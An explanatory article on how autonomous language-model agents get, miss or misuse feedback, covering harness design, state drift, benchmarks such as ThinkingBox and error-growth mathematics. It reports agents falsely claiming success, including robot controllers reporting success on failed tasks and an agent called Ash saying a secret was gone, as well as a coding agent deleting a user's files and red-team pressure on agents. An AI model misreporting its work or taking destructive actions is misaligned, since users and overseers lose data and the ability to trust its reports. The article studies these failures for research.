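# Feedback mechanisms for autonomous AI agents that act without ground truth

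## What does it mean for an agent to act without ground truth?

An autonomous AI agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent may edit a software project's files, book travel, answer a company's support mail or move a robot arm. Its environment is the files, database records, web pages or physical objects that its actions can change. The environment state is the condition of those things at a given moment.

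In this field, ground truth means information that depends on the actual state or outcome, regardless of what the agent believes. An agent acts without ground truth when it keeps choosing actions without receiving any such information. Its errors then go uncorrected. For example, if a flight booking fails but the agent still has it recorded as successful, the agent goes on to reserve a hotel for the same dates.

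### One turn of an agent

A language model can only produce text. To open a file, send an email or search the web, it writes a request to run a tool, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. They give the harness six jobs: turning raw signals from the environment into something the model can use, selecting what enters the model's input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing records, and checking or constraining the work.

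Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a code file. The harness sends the model this request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, adds the output (three failures) to the conversation, and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This round trip is one turn. On the second turn, the model requests to read two files. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. It then replies without a tool request: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

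The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the closing message marks the work as complete and returns control to the user. The rule does not depend on the state of the file, so the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and written the same sentence.

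In the standard vocabulary, the edit is an action and the test output is an observation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent's action $a_t$ moves it to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may be partial or noisy. Because the state is hidden, the agent has to choose its next action based on the history $h_t$ of its observations and actions. For a software agent, all of that history comes through tools, and the agent can only infer the parts of the state that no tool returns. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, divides tools into observation tools, which return part of the state, and action tools, which change it.

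### Open and closed loops

Control engineers classify systems by whether they use the result of one action to choose the next. A house boiler on a timer is under open-loop control. It burns from six to eight each morning whatever the temperature indoors, so the house overheats on a mild day and stays cold if someone leaves a window open. A thermostat provides closed-loop control. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the one the owner chose, and switches the boiler on or off to reduce the difference. The timer is cheaper and works well enough where two hours of burning have a predictable effect. The thermostat can correct for weather and open windows, but only as far as its sensor allows. If it hangs above a radiator, it will keep the air there at twenty degrees while the rest of the room stays cold.

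Li and colleagues apply the distinction to language-model agents. In their open-loop case, the agent receives one initial observation $o_0$ and carries out a predetermined sequence of actions. Its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, is $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$. In the closed-loop case, the policy is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and every new observation can change the next action. Their open-loop examples include HuggingGPT, which plans a full sequence of tasks from the user's request and does not revise it during execution, and TaskBench, a test in which a model lays out the tools it would call but gets no results from them. Their closed-loop examples include Mobile-Bench, where an agent operating a phone updates its plan from what the screen shows.

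The survey classifies whole environments as open-loop or closed-loop, but its definition depends on what the agent does with its observations, and an agent can close the loop on one quantity while leaving it open on another. For example, a coding agent building a web page has a closed loop on test results if it reruns the tests after each edit, but an open loop on the page's appearance if it never opens the finished page in a browser.

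### Four reasons why the truth is missing

People call an agent "blind" in at least four different situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the ground truth is available but the agent does not check it. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build web pages from a designer's images, told agents to read the design before writing each page and to compare each page with it afterward. According to the logs, agents inspected no screenshots in 44.5% of runs and made no page-by-page comparison in 73.0%. Inability does not explain the difference between products, because Codex accepts images but never opened a screenshot in 71.1% of its runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents cameras and control of a robot arm, and they frequently declared success despite failures they could have observed. In principle, this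 is the easiest situation to remedy because a tool can fetch the missing information. Telling agents to look is evidently not enough, but the harness can fetch the state itself and reject a final message until the comparison has been made.

An agent that books a flight often sees only a confirmation page. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. The confirmation page is a proxy signal, something the agent observes in place of the outcome. Whether a signal is a proxy depends on the question. For example, a test run is ground truth about whether the test passes but a proxy for whether customers can log in. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* does not make this distinction when it gives tool results in general as examples of "ground truth" from the environment.

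Proxies often mislead coding agents. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either didn't check what the user would actually do or checked a helper, stub or other substitute instead. For instance, an internal routine could pass the agent's own test while the live service remained unchanged. Because the figure covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often a substitute check is good enough. Wrong information that looks normal is also harder to catch than an error message. In an experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites, agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%. The remedy, where one exists, is to check the outcome without relying on the proxy, such as by looking up a reservation with the airline under the passenger's name.

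For some tasks the truth exists but arrives too late. An agent that reorders stock for a shop cannot know on the day of the order whether it bought too much, because that depends on next month's sales. The delay can also be only seconds long. In Bai and colleagues' simulation, each model reply takes eight seconds while the scene keeps moving, and some events last only 16 to 20 seconds, enough time for about two replies. An observation can also arrive promptly but already be out of date, a defect that *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists alongside delay and uncertainty. More observation does not help in these cases, but the shop's agent can place small or cancellable orders, work from a forecast, or pass a large purchase to a person, and it can use the late result for the next order. For fast events, Bai and colleagues let the model write a short program that reads the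 sensors and adjusts the robot's movements without waiting for another reply.

Finally, for some tasks no one can say what the right result is. If someone asks an agent for an overview of the electric bicycle market, experts may disagree about whether the overview is comprehensive. Anthropic points out that even "correct" depends on the purpose, since a quick market scan and the checks before an acquisition call for different standards. Observing the environment cannot settle such a disagreement. Some parts of the work can still be checked, such as a company's quarterly revenue or whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. For the rest, the client can set a standard in advance, or people or other models can judge the work, though someone else might reasonably reject their verdict.

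### Seeing the state and seeing whether it is good

An agent can see its whole environment and still not learn whether it did well. The usual mathematical model of hidden information, the partially observable Markov decision process, hides the state of the environment from the agent. Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from numerical rewards, has mostly assumed that the agent can still see the reward, which measures how good the result was. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study the opposite case in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent sees the state, but a second process, the monitor, controls whether it sees the reward. At each step the monitor returns either the true reward or a blank, written $\bot$.

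Their everyday example is a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent then receives nothing, although the task has not changed and the supervisor, if present, would give the same rewards as before. A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. In some settings the agent can accept a penalty to see the reward, or reach a place where the reward becomes visible, but in others the reward always stays hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with three moves: right leads to a snake, up leads to gold bars, and left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent never sees the outcome of going left, so practice cannot resolve the uncertainty. Their algorithm tries hard to observe every reward that it can, assumes the worst about those that stay hidden, and so takes the gold. This is sensible if the worst case is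 what matters, but the agent misses the chest when it is there. The model also assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, which excludes false success messages.

Agents doing ordinary computer work can face something close to a hidden reward. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that one agent failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks carried out through typed commands. The agent had largely kept its record of intermediate work intact. It finished 35 of the 45 tasks with a report, and every report stated that it had verified all the specified requirements. But it lacked the acceptance criterion, the grader's tests, because no harness in the study showed them to the agent. It had to invent its own checks, which it then passed. The paper concludes that checking cannot substitute for supplying the criterion. A sample of failures does not fully support that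 conclusion, since it leaves out the tasks where the agent's own checks were adequate, but it does show that the agent could have access to the state and still not know whether the grader would accept its work.

### Where the feedback comes from

A language model on its own has no sensor. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the model is therefore open-loop and that the harness is the controller that closes the loop. In their account, the model receives only the text that the harness assembles for it. It carries nothing from one step to the next unless the harness puts it back into that text, and it can correct an error only if the harness gives it information about the error. They also count the speed of correction among the harness's properties. They define "control lag" as the number of steps between the harness detecting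 something wrong and the correction reaching the model, which meanwhile continues to act on a corrupted record.

One experiment measured how much the harness matters, using three models and three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks. The minimal harness had no retries, output checks or recovery. An improved one added retries and a better selection of what the model reads, and the full one added self-checks at every step, detection of repeated actions, and rollback to earlier states. Moving from minimal to full raised the share of solved tasks by 13.0 percentage points for GLM-5.1 and by 8.5 for both GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Swapping models under the same harness changed the share by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

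This is decent evidence that harnesses matter, but Zhang and colleagues picked models that stood close together on a leaderboard, so the differences between models were small from the start. They also call the minimal harness open-loop, although agents using it could work for up to 50 steps and solved more than half the tasks. By Li and colleagues' definition, an agent that acts on tool results already has a closed loop. How much an agent gains from feedback also seems to depend on its model. Moving from the improved harness to the full one, which mainly added checking and recovery, raised GLM-5.1's score by 9.0 points, GPT-5.4's by 5.0 and Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5.

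The open-loop argument doesn't account for the model usually choosing when to seek feedback. In the auth.ts example, the harness ran the tests because the model asked for them. Guo and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models themselves to verify their work and recover from errors. Responding to the general point, Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses have grown more elaborate as models improved, and that no better model can make up for a missing feedback path. They are right about missing paths, but a model can also leave an available path unused or receive feedback that doesn't change what it does. In three of the 35 confident reports from Terminal-Bench 4, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks, blamed it on something outside its work, and stopped. The grader's tests then failed on the same items the agent had dismissed.

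*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) isolates the choice of when to look by making some looks harmful. In its 60 small puzzle worlds, the agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record locks the fact it needs to change. DeepSeek Flash rarely read that record, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of the harmful reads, and repeating it at every record removed most of them, but none of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

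## How does an agent lose track of what it has done?

A language-model agent usually keeps no separate record of its environment. It infers the state of its files or bookings from the conversation so far. If an action fails and the conversation doesn't make this clear, the model continues as though the action had worked, like the agent that reserved a hotel after its flight booking had failed. State drift is the growing gap between the state the agent infers and the actual state.

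Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the agent's estimate of the actual state $s_t$. An agent that never checks the results of its actions updates this estimate by $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$, where $f$ applies the effect that action $a_t$ is supposed to have. The actual state changes according to what the action really does. If one action fails, the estimate becomes wrong, and it stays wrong even if every later action works, because $f$ starts from a wrong $\hat{s}_t$. Barring luck, the agent can correct the estimate only by observing the actual state.

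### The missing folder

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a folder named `anuraag_xyz project`. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent replied that it could not rename the folder while working inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

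The agent first ran `mkdir` to create the new folder one level up, next to the old one. The folder apparently was never created, but the agent carried on as if it had been. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move every file into it. On Windows, this command moves loose files but not subfolders, so when the agent found the subfolders still in place, it moved them one at a time. The user couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to retrieve the files from the missing folder, but by then the original folder was empty too, and it told him, "I have lost your data."

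ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* reports that the user's GitHub post is gone. Readers copied some of the commands and replies into a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The AI Incident Database's entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it calls a purported record of the full session.

The usual explanation for the loss comes from the user's analysis. When the Windows `move` command is given one file and a destination that doesn't exist, it treats the destination as a new name for the file. If this happened to each file, every file took the name `anuraag_xyz project` and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained. WinBuzzer reports this as fact, while the AI Incident Database entry uses "reportedly" and "allegedly".

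The caution is justified. The user wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. On Hacker News, one commenter objected that `move` refuses to send several files to a single file name. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with that name, but the session output shows none. PowerShell, the other common Windows command line, has its own version of `move`. According to Microsoft's documentation, it gives the first item the missing folder's name, then stops with an error because a file with that name already exists. If the first commenter and the documentation are right, most of the files should have stayed where they were with either command line. Nobody has explained why they vanished, and the failure of `mkdir` is only inferred from the folder's absence. The agent said that the command "likely failed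 silently", but it was guessing from the same conversation that had misled it.

A read-back, meaning a separate check of the state after an action, would have helped whichever explanation is right. After `mkdir`, the agent could have listed the parent folder with `dir ..`. If the new folder was missing, the agent would have had no reason to move anything. If the folder did exist and something else went wrong, listing the destination after the first `move` would have shown that the files had not arrived, while the subfolders were still safe. The agent later stated that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. But its `move` commands referred to the parent folder, so listing that folder the same way might well have worked, and a refusal would have been a good reason to stop.

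Even without a read-back, a failed `mkdir` should have been detectable from its exit code. Commands normally return zero after success and another number after failure. Either the harness did not pass this number to the model, or the model did not act on it.

### Between the model and the harness

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) defines an "intent-execution gap" between a model and its harness. (Gaurav Gupta is not the owner of the lost files.) The harness can execute something other than what the model intended, or report back something other than what happened. For example, a model may intend to replace one call to a function, but the harness replaces every matching call in the file. The harness may also shorten a long output and cut out the failed test that the model needed to see.

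Their own harness, Simple Strands Agent, addresses both directions. After each shell command, the model receives the command, its status and exit code, the output and any error text. If the output is too long, the harness cuts the middle rather than the end, because test summaries tend to come last. An edit request has to include enough neighboring text to identify a single place in the file. If it matches several places, the harness rejects it and helps the model narrow it down. After a successful edit, the harness returns a diff listing the lines removed and added, whereas a simpler harness might return only "edit succeeded".

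Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues that the strict matching is still necessary even though the diff exposes any wrong edit, because the model sees the diff only after the wrong edit is in the file. The model must then decide whether to undo the edit, repair it or carry on, and all the text of the repair stays in its input, where it can distract from the task.

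To test the harness, Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models on four sets of programming tasks, mostly repairs to real software projects, for a total of about 154,000 runs. Developers had published scores for their own models on 66 combinations of model and task set. The new harness matched 44 of these scores within its margin of error, exceeded 17 and fell short of 5. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench-Pro, where the public test environments accidentally include later versions of the code. This leak raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%.

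So a fairly simple harness with clear feedback is enough to reach the developers' own results. We can't tell from this how much the clear feedback contributes, because the developers' harnesses may provide similar feedback and the Amazon harness also adjusts its prompts and tools to each family of models. The experiment with three harnesses described earlier is better evidence that feedback matters, because it changed the harness while keeping the model fixed.

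An agent can also start to drift before it runs any tool. Gupta and colleagues found that a model that reasons for too long begins to assume things about its environment that it could have looked up, and may then skip a check altogether. A model that reasons too little repeats calls or explores in a poor order. They therefore told models to reason just enough to choose the next action and then gather evidence. Claude models responded well to a numerical target, such as an instruction to make at least 50 tool calls. Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls to reach the target, so the researchers told them only to use tools as much as possible. In *'We may be flying blind'*, a *Fortune* article on the research, Lichtenberg (2026) writes "the longer the chain of thought, the further the drift". This claim is stronger than the paper's, which also holds that some reasoning is necessary.

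The same runs provide a way to see an agent move away from a solution it had nearly reached. At each step, the researchers compared the agent's code with repairs already known to work. Let $\phi(x)$ be the set of changes that distinguish a version $x$ from the original code. The distance from the nearest known repair $x^*$ is then

$$D(t) = \min_{x^*}\left(1 - \frac{|\phi(x_t) \cap \phi(x^*)|}{|\phi(x^*)|}\right).$$

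$D(t)$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced a whole repair. Backtracking is the amount by which $D(t)$ exceeds the lowest value reached so far. For example, if the repair consists of six changes and the agent has made three of them, $D$ is 0.5. If it then undoes one, $D$ rises to 0.67 and backtracking is 0.17. The agent sees neither number, so it can write a correct fix and later remove it without any signal that it has moved further from the repair. The measure also wrongly treats a correct repair as far from a solution if it is unlike any in the reference set.

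### Grading by the final records

An outside observer can detect drift by inspecting what the agent left behind and ignoring what it says. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test that does this. In its main example, a traveler asks a support agent to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the traveler finds out at check-in.

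ThinkingBox starts each run from a fixed set of records and lets the agent change them only through the tools provided. A second language model plays the customer and reveals details such as the booking reference when the agent asks. At the end, the test program fetches the records through functions hidden from the agent and compares them with the expected ones. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution. The order of the agent's tool calls normally doesn't matter, because different sequences can produce the same correct records. If the database doesn't show whether a requirement was met, a language model answers a narrow question, such as whether the agent told the customer that the room was subject to availability.

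The benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, auto insurance, travel, online banking and consulting. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task, restoring the original records before each attempt. It reports three measures:

- pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed.
- pass@20 is the share of tasks that the model completes at least once in 20 attempts.
- pass^20 is the share of tasks that it completes in all 20.

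| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

GPT-5.4 had the best average of the 12. It completed 128 tasks (25.25%) in all 20 attempts and 45 tasks in none. On the other 334, about two thirds of the benchmark, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed from the same starting records. If every task had been equally hard, with a 65.36% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of succeeding all 20 times would have been about 0.02%. The actual share is much higher because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

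Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 have almost equal averages, but Kimi completed 427 tasks at least once and only 16 every time, while Opus completed 355 at least once and 70 every time. Completing more tasks at least once is useful if someone can recognize the successful attempt and discard the others. But an agent gets only one attempt at a hotel guest's request, and even with several, it couldn't choose the best one if it can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

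Microsoft also read the failed runs and assigned each to one main category. On average, in 77.5% of them the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. In 12.1%, the agent successfully changed a record, but it was the wrong record or the new value was wrong. Another 7.9% failed because of the reply to the customer, and in 2.5% the agent looked things up but never attempted the required change.

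As Microsoft describes it, the quiet-room agent belongs to the last and smallest category. In the largest, the conversation usually contained some sign of trouble, and the agent either misread it or had no working alternative. Most of these failures therefore differ from those of an agent that gets no feedback at all. An agent can also notice an error without recovering from it, so the high rate at which agents flag explicit tool errors in other experiments is little evidence of what they do next. The categories don't show how many of the failed runs ended with a claim of success, so they can't be used to estimate how common false success is.

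These percentages are for models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do considerably better. Results also vary too much between domains for one average to mean much. GPT-5.2 completed 70.20% of attempts in retail and 22.40% in auto insurance.

### Believed and actual success

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of success directly, using a simulated household robot. A language model controlled a one-armed wheeled robot through tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing. To finish a task, the model had to call another tool and state whether it had succeeded. The researchers then checked this statement against the positions of the objects in the simulator.

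GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 had a robot put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf successfully in every run, and Qwen3 Coder did so in 80% of runs. The next task, swapping the mug and the cube, is harder because the robot can hold only one object and has to set the other down somewhere. Claude succeeded in all 16 of its runs, DeepSeek in 75.5% of 306, Qwen in 66.2% of 320 and GPT-4.1 in 44.4% of 81.

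DeepSeek reported success in every run of both tasks, including about 75 failed attempts at the swap. GPT-4.1 and Qwen also reported success after some of their failures. Claude had no failures in its few runs, so there is little evidence of how it would describe one. Sometimes a model refused to start a task because it believed it had already completed it.

The robot could check its surroundings with a tool that listed nearby objects and their locations, and its placement tool gave the reason when a placement failed. The models often used this feedback to recover, for instance by choosing another spot when the first was occupied, but they sometimes treated a failed recovery as successful. Shaji and colleagues ran heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Compression can make a model worse, so the rates may not carry over to the full versions or to current models.

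False beliefs could also persist after the task. The robot saved each final report in a memory it could search before similar tasks, labeled with the model's belief about whether it had succeeded. The memories reduced the number of tool calls, but while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek succeeded slightly more often, Qwen got slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that mislabeled memories were the cause, and they recommend that a person or a separate model check each result before the robot stores it.

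An agent can also carry out a command correctly and be wrong about what the command achieved. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a virtual machine, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. One researcher gave an agent named Ash a fictional password to keep secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" option, and she approved this twice. Ash then said the reset was complete.

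The reset disabled the mail program on Ash's own machine, which does not delete messages from the mail provider's server. Ash did not properly verify that the secret was gone, and it had cut off its access to the mailbox where it could have checked. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had finished a task when the system state showed otherwise. They wanted to establish that such failures occur, and they actively provoked them without using the security settings that the software's developers recommend, so the study does not show how often the failures would happen in ordinary use.

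In the same study, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise its own way of tracking its replies. Eventually they told it to respond only to unread messages, so it could rely on the mailbox to record which were new.

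## How fast do errors grow, and does the goal drift too?

Consider an agent that has to get every step of a task right and cannot repair a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 95% per step, the chance is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. Setting $p^n = 0.5$ gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(p)}.$$

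The chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. Few people would hand over a task with an even chance of failing. For a 95% chance of success, the task can be only about 5 steps long at $p = 0.99$ and 51 at $p = 0.999$.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

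The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Real tasks often violate all three assumptions. A coding agent that breaks a test can usually edit the file again. If an agent with 0.99 accuracy per step repaired nine in ten of its errors, its half-success length would rise from 69 steps to 693. Errors also cluster. An agent that misreads a request may get every later step wrong in that run and none wrong in the next, so more runs finish without an error than $p^n$ predicts. If accuracy falls during the task, however, $p^n$ overestimates the chance of success.

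### Errors that add up

Other errors accumulate without ending the task. Imagine an agent that tracks the oil in a tank by subtracting each delivery from its previous figure, without ever reading the gauge. Let $e_n$ be the difference between its figure and the true amount after $n$ deliveries. A simple model is

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b + w_n.$$

Here $w_n$ is a random error that averages zero, $b$ is a constant bias, and $a$ is the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks at each step. For the tank, $a$ is 1 because the existing error neither grows nor shrinks.

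Random errors partly cancel. If they are independent and typically 1 liter each, their sum after $n$ deliveries is typically $\sqrt{n}$ liters, or 10 liters after 100 deliveries. A bias grows in proportion to $n$ because every error is in the same direction. If the meter is biased by 0.1 liters per delivery, the total bias also reaches 10 liters after 100 deliveries. After that, the bias is the larger error, although it would be hard to notice in a trial of ten deliveries.

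When $a$ is greater than 1, the system is unstable and the error multiplies at every step. For example, suppose a bacterial culture grows by 20% an hour and a forecast of its weight starts off wrong by 1 gram. The forecast will be wrong by 6.2 grams after 10 hours and, if the growth lasts, by 9.1 kilograms after 50.

| Steps | Random error of 1 per step | Bias of 0.1 per step | Initial error of 1, growing 20% per step |
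|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 83 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | more than $10^{791}$ |

If $a$ is less than 1, old errors fade, and even with a constant bias $b$, the error levels off at $b/(1-a)$. For example, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, the error settles at 0.5.

These laws suit quantities such as totals, positions and stock levels, but not yes-or-no facts. In the Gemini CLI case, a single missing folder made the agent's picture of the files badly wrong.

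### Observations that arrive only some of the time

An occasional observation can pull an estimate back toward the truth, but in an unstable system it may come too late. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how often observations have to arrive. They had in mind vehicles that navigate by wireless sensors whose messages sometimes get lost. Their estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the next state from a model of the system and corrects the prediction when a noisy measurement comes in. Each measurement arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. For a single unstable quantity, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

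$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

With $a = 1.2$, at least 31% of the measurements have to arrive. In a simulation where the error grew by a factor of 1.25 per step, the threshold was 36%. The estimation error grew sharply when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did.

This happens because longer gaps are less likely but let the error grow more. The chance of missing at least $j$ measurements in a row is $(1-\lambda)^j$, while the squared error grows by a factor of $a^{2j}$ over the gap. The average squared error is finite only if $a^2(1-\lambda)$ is below 1. For $a = 1.2$, this product is 1.008 at an arrival rate $\lambda$ of 30% and 0.994 at 31%.

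Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, objects that the threshold depends on how one measures the error. If one averages the size of the error instead of its square, the threshold falls to $1 - 1/|a|$, or 17% for $a = 1.2$. At an arrival rate of 25%, the average error is therefore finite but the average squared error is infinite. The system's behavior doesn't change abruptly at 31%, the threshold for the squared error, since every measurement that arrives still reduces the error. Squaring gives more weight to the large errors that build up during rare long gaps between measurements. The squared error is the right measure for a vehicle that a single large error can wreck, but perhaps not for a forecast that someone revises every day.

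Whether measurements arrive at random also matters. A measurement that arrives reliably every tenth step keeps the error bounded, even though the rate is only 10%, because no gap is longer than ten steps. The theorem covers linear systems with Gaussian noise, so the 31% figure does not give a checking rate for language-model agents.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Researchers found a related problem in programs trained to imitate experts. Suppose a program learns to steer a racing car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do at the edge. Once a small mistake takes the car there, the program is likely to make another.

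Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how errors can grow when a program imitates an expert. If the program chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, with loss capped at 1 per step. With a 0.1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

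*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the program is completely lost from then on, it pays 1 for each of the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps. The expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1),$$

which exceeds neither $T$ nor $T^2\epsilon$. In the example, it comes to about 4.9. The assumption here is the same as in $p^n$, that the program never recovers, but this formula also counts how much of the task the first mistake spoils.

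The remedy was to collect corrections in the states the program itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger. It first trains a program on the expert's recordings. It then lets the program drive, asks the expert for the right action in each state the program visited, adds these answers to the data, and retrains on everything. After enough rounds, some version of the program has an extra loss of roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the program's own states and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right afterward.

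If the expert can get the car back to the middle within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong turn takes the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The expert also has to say what to do in many states, most of which a good driver would never visit.

### Models that see their own errors

A language model also rereads its past mistakes, because they stay in the conversation. To measure the effect, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

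Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered directly. A model with constant accuracy would fail that early if it were right about 95.5% of the time, which is lower than Qwen3-32B's first-turn accuracy. The researchers also scored each addition separately, starting from the model's previous total, and found that accuracy fell from turn to turn.

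The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

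Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but no more resistant to earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. A plausible explanation is that language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and a conversation full of wrong sums most naturally continues with another wrong sum.

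Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, and the harness drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their previous answers. For models that didn't reason before answering, showing only the most recent turns also helped. But that works here because the last total contains everything needed to compute the next one, whereas an agent's recent turns seldom contain everything it needs for its next step.

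Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn, measured as the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every addition were equally likely to fail, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 additions. These models are from 2025, so current ones can do at least this much.

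Adding numbers is very different from running a business, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on a text-based household game. This is weak evidence because they looked for annotations that described an agent repeating its mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it is still missing the same information.

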